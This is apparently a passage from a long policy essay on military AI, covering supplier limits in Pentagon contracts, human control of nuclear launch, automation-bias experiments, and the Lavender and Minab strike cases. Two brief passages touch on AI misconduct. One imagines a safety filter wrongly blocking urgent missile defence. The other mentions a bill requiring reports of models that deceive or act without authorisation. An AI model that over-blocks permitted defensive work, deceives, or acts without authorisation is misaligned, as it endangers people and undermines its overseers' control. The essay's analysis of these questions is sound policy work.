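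The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon may prohibit very little, because its ban applies only where policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Slotkin's bill also refers to rules as they stood at a fixed time, but a statute would bind every supplier and the military itself. Only OpenAI and the Pentagon can enforce or amend their contract.

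Restricting the models to the cloud may be a more effective limit, because a drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre. But this restriction does little to limit planning software, which runs in headquarters with good connections, so a model in the cloud could still help produce the list of 100 names.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products' flaws. A developer has seen the failed tests and knows what changed between versions, while the buyer may see only the finished model. A supplier that knows its product is unsafe for a particular use should not certify it for that use, even if the military asks. A company can also refuse without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

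Amodei's point about reliability resembles the crane maker's, and it should no longer apply if a later model passes suitable tests. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is different, because the company would object even if Claude were very good at surveillance. The ban reflects a judgement about how the government should treat citizens, and Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question.

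Voters who dislike how a president fights a war can vote for another party, but they cannot vote out a supplier's chief executive. A supplier's limit may also block urgent defence that its drafters did not mean to prohibit. Suppose missiles are approaching a base and its staff ask a model to assign interceptors to the missiles. If a safety filter treats the request as autonomous warfare and blocks it, people may die.

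Company limits also have the weakness that critics find in Directive 3000.09, because whoever wrote them can lift them. Anthropic had already loosened its terms once before the dispute. When one supplier refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another, as it did within days. A refusal may still draw attention to a danger, but it cannot ensure that American weapons never work in the way the company feared.

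NSPM-11, the June memorandum, contains clauses on ending contracts and on suppliers disabling systems already in the field. The military can find a replacement if a company declines a contract or ends one with enough notice, but a company that disables a system during an operation may leave soldiers without a tool they were relying on. A government has good reason to forbid that, whatever it thinks of the company's principles.

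A complete prohibition would have a drawback, though. Suppose a supplier discovers after delivery that its model systematically mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. Somebody ought to be able to stop the system quickly, and the supplier may be the only one who knows about the fault.

Gillibrand's bill would require suppliers to share what they know about problems with their models, but leave the military to decide whether to keep using them. Companies that provide the most advanced models would have to report thefts, tampering and other security breaches to the Pentagon within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or action without authorisation. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell Congress, and could not later claim that it had not known about the problem.

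This would work only if suppliers reported their failures candidly. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk, a company might reasonably fear that admitting a problem would bring penalties beyond losing the contract. Congress could reduce that fear by protecting firms that report in good faith and by requiring a hearing before the Pentagon labels a company a risk.

### What courts can review

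Anthropic could get into court because the designation cost it business, but most people affected by a military decision cannot. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, denying the link. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit, the same court that Anthropic has now petitioned, dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to attack.

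Under a new statute, judges could check whether the secretary personally signed a waiver or whether notice reached Congress within five days. Those questions are far easier to answer than whether human judgement was "appropriate". But somebody would still need the right to sue. Foreign victims would face the same obstacle as the factory's owners, and in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not sue merely because a law had reduced their institution's power.

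Secrecy makes review even harder. Judges can read classified documents in private, but they rarely have the expertise to challenge what the documents say about a weapon. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it on national security grounds, without requiring a judge to read it first. The report, made public decades later, described problems with the aircraft's maintenance and said little about the secret equipment on board.

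In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. Courts can reasonably defer to such a document on how a software failure might affect an operation, but deference is less reasonable when the author's department is in dispute with the company and the company had no chance to answer beforehand. Courts are competent to require that chance even if they do not understand the model.

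The president might also argue that some limits are unconstitutional because they interfere with the command of troops in battle. Congress has a strong reply, since the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them. A ban on buying a class of weapon is therefore easier to defend as constitutional than an instruction on how to fight a particular battle. Congress can also enforce a spending ban without waiting for someone to sue, by refusing money for the weapon in the following year's budget.

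## Arrangements that reserve nuclear launch decisions to humans

In November 2024 the United States used the term "human control" about nuclear weapons in an understanding with China. In March 2026, under a different president, American delegates rejected the same term in talks on autonomous weapons. Governments agree more widely about nuclear launches than about any other use of military AI, mostly for practical reasons. Launch decisions would be rare and would go through one office, so nobody needs software to handle hundreds a day. Leaders do not want to give up the power, and an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation. Because governments give up so little by promising human control here, the promise is weak evidence of restraint. The texts also do not specify what the person in charge must know or how much time they must have.

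### From first warning to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. The times below are approximate and come mainly from former officers, especially Bruce Blair, who served on a missile crew in the 1970s and later studied nuclear command.

| Step | Who acts | Main safeguard | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and assess | Warning officers | Two different kinds of sensor | A few minutes |
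| Decide | The president | Advice, which the president may ignore | Six to ten minutes |
| Authenticate and send | Officers at the Pentagon | A code that proves the president's identity | About two minutes |
| Launch | Missile crews | Sealed codes, coded locks, two-person rule | A minute or two for silos, about 15 for submarines |

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within about a minute. Ground radars detect it several minutes later, once it climbs above their horizon. Warning officers check whether the two agree, since satellites and radars work on different physical principles and are unlikely to produce the same error. If the attack may be real, the officers set up a call in which the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the options to the president.

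A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast could take half that. Assessing the warning, reaching the president and getting American missiles out of their silos use up most of the 30 minutes. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan complained of having six minutes "to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". The president has to decide this quickly only if he or she wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. The president could wait, because American submarines at sea would survive the attack. The president could also order a first strike without any warning of an enemy attack, in which case there would be no deadline.

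To order a nuclear launch, the president reads a code from a card to a senior officer at the Pentagon, whose staff then send the crews a short encrypted message. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe. They enter an unlock code, which they receive only with the message, and turn switches too far apart for one person to reach. A second crew elsewhere must do the same. The crews' procedure applies the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes.

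These precautions protect well against a rogue officer or a forged order, but do very little to prevent a bad decision by the president. No one else, including the defense secretary, has to agree to a launch. The officer at the Pentagon confirms the president's identity but does not judge whether the order is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. But military lawyers review the standard options in advance, so a crew has good reason to presume that an authentic order is lawful. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

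### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack.

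The following June, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and again the sensors had detected no missiles. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been putting 2s in place of zeros.

The Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, depended more on one person. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been sure. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and he knew the radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds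 for rocket flames.

In each case people checked the alarm against raw sensor data or their own sense of how a war would begin. A good checklist might have prompted the checks made in 1979 and 1980, but it is hard to imagine one that covered Petrov's reasoning. Still, his role is easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything and some specialists think Soviet commanders would have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. The record also makes human judgement look better than it is, because nobody would have been left to study a false alarm that ended in nuclear war.

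Simple arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that the warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, false alarms will outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, about 10 in 11 alarms from the same system would signal a real attack. Sensors cannot measure this underlying chance of attack, because estimating it requires judging another government's intentions.

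Even if better software reduced false alarms tenfold, they would still outnumber real ones by ten to one on an ordinary day. But officers who had seen far fewer false alarms might be quicker to believe the next one.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of the launch decision. Its Perimeter system, also known as the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, flashes and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly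 across the country, radioing launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version with no officers in the bunker and rejected it. A serious argument for the version they built was that its automation could give leaders more time, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Real judgement requires information, time, competence, power to refuse and clear responsibility. The officers in the bunker would have had some power to refuse but much less information, with very little beyond the machine's readings and a dead telephone line. Because Moscow kept the system secret, it could not deter anyone. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Read literally, most promises that humans will decide on nuclear use would permit such a system, because leaders switch it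 on and officers fire the rockets.

### What governments have promised

| Commitment | Key wording | Form | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not binding |
| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A sentence in a summary of their meeting | Not binding |
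| US Congress, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in the defence act for 2025 | Law, but with no penalty or procedure |
| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Resolution 80/23 | Recommendation |
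| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Spoken account by the US treasury secretary | Not binding |

The 2022 promise is unusually broad because the word "informing" extends it to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, as well as the launch order. But American support for it has become harder to trace. The State Department included the same promise in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other governments endorsed that November. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of Resolution 80/23, attributes the promise only to France and Britain.

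The 2024 understanding with China covers less. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) refers only to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", not to anything that comes before it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement, so the American account is not the only source for it.

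Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, a statement of policy by Congress, is the only commitment in the table with the force of domestic law, so a president cannot cancel it by memorandum. But it is worded as what AI "should not" do, and officials who ignore it lose no funding. A bill that members of both parties introduced in 2023 was firmer, because it sought to bar federal spending on launches by AI without meaningful human control. The nuclear ban in the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would also be firmer than section 1638.

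Mexico proposed UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly demanded human control over whole nuclear command systems, including warning and communications. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this control, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

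Britain and France opposed a resolution that cites their own policy as an example. They may have objected to its wider scope, or to discussing nuclear command in UN forums at all. The US delegation responded to a companion resolution on military AI by warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. States were still divided a year later. On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and all nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

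### The Trump-Xi understanding

The newest commitment is also the least certain. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of what he said. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other covers only a "major military operation". A nuclear launch would surely count as major, but Bessent does not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks.

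AsiaOne's only source for the agreement itself is Bessent's spoken remarks; it cites no written text. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, since an officer who passes on a machine's order is involved in it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

The two governments had agreed on more practical measures in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and adds that the two militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". None of this mentions nuclear launch. In a false alarm, though, a working telephone line might help more than another statement about human control, because one side could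 ask the other what was happening.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

Suppose an American president alone decides whether to launch, as the 2024 sentence requires. One program has combined the satellite and radar data into a single estimate, a 97% probability that an attack is under way. Another has narrowed hundreds of possible responses to three and ranked them. The staff say there are four minutes left. The president still makes the decision, but software has shaped nearly everything the president knows about it.

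Merging the sensor data may be the most dangerous part. If satellites and radars each raise a false alarm one time in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together one time in a million. Now suppose that one program interprets both, and a fault makes it misread both sets of data one time in 10,000. A false alarm in which the screen shows two sensors in agreement becomes about 100 times more likely. Klare reports that former officers and other experts also worry that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead to a hasty launch.

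Software can bias a president's decision even when it makes no errors. If it lists three kinds of strike but not the option to wait, the president may never consider waiting. If it calculates that silo missiles will be lost in four minutes, the loss may seem more urgent than the chance that the warning is false. Staff could introduce the same bias without software, and the standard American options predate modern AI. But a president under pressure can question a general more easily than a ranked list that software produced in seconds.

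AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. A program that identified missiles a minute sooner could give the president another minute to think. It might also have spotted the faulty chip of 1980 before anyone started a bomber's engines. But commanders may use the saved time to act earlier. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at a forum before the meeting on the ban treaty warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

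Militaries are already using AI in work close to nuclear launch decisions. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large volumes of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. This does not establish that AI issues warnings or picks targets, since the command also does a great deal of routine analysis. Kimball also argued that speed could weaken oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Staff write nuclear plans long before a crisis, and a president with six minutes to decide has no time to revise them.

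### Proposals that go further

The Arms Control Association notes that Senator Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. This would keep people responsible for the plans as well as the final order. The bill would need to define AI carefully, because planners have used computers to assign warheads to targets since the 1960s. A ban that covered simple calculation would be unworkable, and one that covered only the newest models would soon be out of date.

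Limits on early warning could be narrower. A state could use AI in one line of assessment and keep another free of it, with separate staff and raw data from at least one kind of sensor. Warning officers would then still have an independent source to check, as they did in 1979. This would duplicate work, and some real warnings might take longer to confirm. Still, keeping a separate line seems better than a complete ban on AI in early warning, which would avoid the shared fault but give up any help AI could offer in catching false alarms.

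Other proposals would change the human part of the procedure. In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested requiring the defense secretary to certify that an order for a first strike is authentic and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. This would add two people who could object in the one situation where there is usually time to do so. It would not help in a false alarm, when the president believes that missiles are already on their way. The president could also dismiss either official, though that would take time and attract attention.

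Dropping plans to launch before enemy warheads land, or keeping silo missiles off alert so that they take hours to ready, would do more to reduce the danger from false alarms. If the missiles could not be launched within ten minutes, a president would have no reason to decide in six. Opponents reply that an enemy could then destroy the missiles in their silos, and that in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again. The first objection is much weaker for the United States, because its submarines at sea could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed. The race is harder to rule out, and each side would want some way to check that the other's missiles were still off alert.

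## Whether people who approve machine recommendations exercise judgement

The Pentagon, treaty supporters and most of the senators who drafted bills in 2026 rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. They disagree about how often that person would catch them, and that frequency determines whether a rule requiring approval protects anyone.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad output, as when a program labels a bus as a troop carrier and an officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the program raised no alert. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

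A heavy workload and a short deadline make automation bias worse because they leave less time to check the machine's recommendations. Opaque output, such as a bare score, gives reviewers nothing to check. Incentives can also favour approval, because an officer has to justify refusing a valid target but can blame the software after approving a bad one. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

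Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which killed three people in two accidents in 2003. Its software failed to recognise friendly aircraft, and its crews usually relied on the automatic settings.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct machine output, known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A reviewer who rejects more recommendations therefore doesn't always exercise better judgement.

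### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by three features, such as the shape of the tail. In each of ten rounds they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

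People changed their answer 23% of the time. With algorithmic advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew most. Harder rounds raised the rate by three or four percentage points. These figures measure influence rather than error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and university education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong algorithmic advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets changed their answers more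 often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 44% of the time, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. That result is doubtful because the researchers analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the expected total of easier rounds with algorithmic advice. The 44% figure therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who kept it.

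The paper suggests that military education explains the cadets' advantage. That may be right, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in between.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in tests of 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

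When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they could not find out that it was guessing. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, so it was not unreasonable to defer.

The two tests differ in many ways, but whether participants could check the evidence probably explains much of the gap in results. The evidence stayed in view during the easier aircraft rounds, but in the drone simulation the mark had disappeared, and participants could not recover it by looking at the image for longer. An officer who receives a name and a score without the underlying evidence cannot check the recommendation either.

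People also defer to human advisers. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. When advised to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 moved again. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again.

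None of these experiments used serving officers. Real targeting staffs have colleagues, lawyers and often days to work, which should help them. But they also have a commander waiting for the list, and nobody in the experiments risked a career by refusing. Random advice is also a poor model of good software, since a reviewer whose program is right 99 times in 100 has much less reason to stay alert. The aircraft test could detect only errors of commission, not what people miss when the software raises no alert.

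### Lavender

The best-known allegation of cursory approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

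If a 10% error rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of them. It would miss a man who had been given a fighter's old phone, for instance.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) still cites reports that operators often treated the program's output as if it were a human decision.

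Testimony from six insiders is good evidence that some reviews were superficial, but it cannot establish how long a typical review took. The army's logs could show this if they recorded when officers opened and closed each file. The remedy also depends on who decided to accept weak matches. If commanders did, an officer who approved one was following policy, and training that officer to distrust the software would have changed little.

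### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go up to 175. The mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

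Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary US military inquiry also concluded that American forces had hit the school. President Trump at first suggested publicly that Iran was responsible. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. As of late October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings or said when it would.

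The fullest account of the cause of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises the investigation, but its headline goes further than the evidence. Bloomberg's sources described several failures, most of which involved people.

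US records still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but logged this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Staff cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Maven recommended the site as a target. Some staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

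If Bloomberg's sources are right, this was an error of omission, the kind the aircraft test could not measure. But Just Security cites other reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. In that case, somebody had spotted the problem, and the failure was the decision to go ahead. Both accounts could be true of different people. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not establish what the person looked at.

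The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators also examined whether AI models were to blame. The newspaper said that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Nobody has publicly established that either program caused the strike.

A reviewer could have found the error from ordinary public sources, which held evidence missing from the military's file. Satellite images showed separate entrances for the school by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had its own website.

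### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on that first day. If each target needed ten minutes of review before the strike, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which would occupy 14 people for a 12-hour shift without breaks. The table gives the time available with fewer staff, and the time left if two people must check every target separately.

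| Reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Time per target, one check | Time per target, two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 3 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 1 minute 5 seconds |

With three reviewers, opening a file and reading its summary might take most of the two minutes. At 20 seconds per target, the pace alleged in Gaza, one person could review all 1,000 targets in under six hours. Fourteen reviewers is a small number for a military that can fly hundreds of aircraft in a day, so if the reviews were too short, it was because commanders assigned too few people.

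Strikes per day do not measure reviews per day, because American officials had been developing targets in Iran for years and staff may have checked many of them long before the war. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, drawing on the Washington Post, says that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the final weeks. The older entries also needed rechecking, because the facts could have changed since the first review.

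The pace seems to have fallen after the first day. In a sworn statement quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that US forces had used "over 2,000 munitions" on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. If those 96 hours were the first four days and the figure is complete, the last three days averaged about 330 targets each. At ten minutes a target, that is enough work for five reviewers.

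### People make mistakes without AI too

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had misidentified the building and their databases listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target had tried to raise the alarm. In August 2021 US forces in Kabul followed a man's car for about eight hours and then killed ten civilians, including seven children. An Air Force investigator partly blamed confirmation bias. Both errors happened without a machine's recommendation, and the staff in Kabul had hours to assess the target.

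The right comparison is between people with the software and people without it, but public evidence on this is poor. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. The software has changed a great deal since, so these results provide little evidence of its accuracy in 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. But the US government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, which could explain the rise.

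Software that improves accuracy can also increase the total number of mistakes if it allows enough additional strikes. A staff that gets 2% of 100 strikes wrong makes two errors. If software halves the error rate but allows ten times as many strikes, the same staff makes ten errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent checking has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a program's output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed, so the two checks need separate sources, as do sensors that warn of a nuclear attack. Reviewers who read the same outdated database will probably miss the same errors.

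After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir also added a function to Maven that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Software that compared every target with recent satellite images could well have identified the school. Such software would be a weaker safeguard if it relied on the same records as the recommendation, or if reviewers took the absence of a warning as proof that someone had checked the target.

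A minimum review time would be easy to write into law, but the experiments give little support for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers and exemptions for urgent defence. That might stop an operator from approving by reflex, but if the rule were applied to a target list, one person could still approve 1,000 strikes in under an hour and a half. In the drone simulation, participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, so reviewers need evidence to examine as well as extra time.

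Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the software's advice, which has reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But their own results are a reason for caution, because participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke, and this did not prevent overtrust.

Planting errors is a more promising way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice. The technique addresses people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A targeting staff could add false entries to its lists in the same way, as long as a separate system made sure none reached an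 aircraft. No public trial has tested this on military targeting staff.

Refusal rates take less work to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose ten names on a list of 100 are wrong. If the officer refuses only one, at least nine errors have got through, so a refusal rate well below the known error rate is a clear warning. A rate of 10% proves much less, because an officer who refused ten names at random would catch only one of the errors on average. Making the rate a target would encourage officers to refuse names at random.

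Training may help, given the cadets' results, but using the software can also weaken the skill that reviewers need. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors after the researchers removed it. Regular practice without the software is a sensible response, though these experiments did not test it. Just Security reports that a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its staff's skills and performance.

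None of these studies tested what happens when reviewers are penalised for refusing a recommendation. If their superiors treat every refusal as a delay, the other remedies are unlikely to achieve much.

### What data would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would give serving targeting officers realistic files for which the researchers know the right answer. One group would work with AI and another without it, and the researchers would also score the software alone. They would vary the workload, plant outdated records and false recommendations, and count the bad targets that officers approved and the good ones they refused. To detect a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 5%, they would need roughly 430 decisions in each group, and more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble one another.

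Militaries could learn more by examining their own records of a random sample of real strikes. Investigators would need to know what the software recommended, which evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took, whether anyone objected, and what was at the site. The unpublished Minab inquiry may contain all of this information for one case.

If officers reviewing targets at the pace of the first day in Iran caught nine in ten planted errors, the Pentagon would have good reason to rely on human approval. If they caught only two in ten, limiting how many targets each officer reviews would protect civilians better than another rule requiring a person to approve each target.

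## Whether combat leaves time for human judgement

Giving each officer fewer targets to review takes more time or more staff, and some defence analysts think militaries fighting a modern war have too little of both.

1. In combat, the force that finds and strikes its enemy faster wins.
2. People are the slowest part of finding and striking.
3. So a force that keeps a person in each decision loses to one that does not.

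CSIS makes a version of this argument, predicting that unmanned forces will produce more data, and demand faster decisions, than human operators can handle.

The first premise is most convincing for duels. If two tank crews spot each other at the same moment, the one that fires first usually survives. The premise is much less convincing for whole wars. For example, the rapid US strikes on Iran had not reopened the Strait of Hormuz months later.

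The second premise depends on how long the rest of an attack takes. A small attack drone flying at 100 km/h needs six minutes to cover 10 km. Its pilot can study the target on the way, so a careful decision may add no time. Armies in Ukraine seem to be shorter of people than of time. CSIS reports that a strike by one small drone typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that launches thousands of drones has good reason to automate this work, but it could automate the flying and leave the decision to the commander.

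Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the person has to decide at the moment of firing.

### A missile 25 km from a ship

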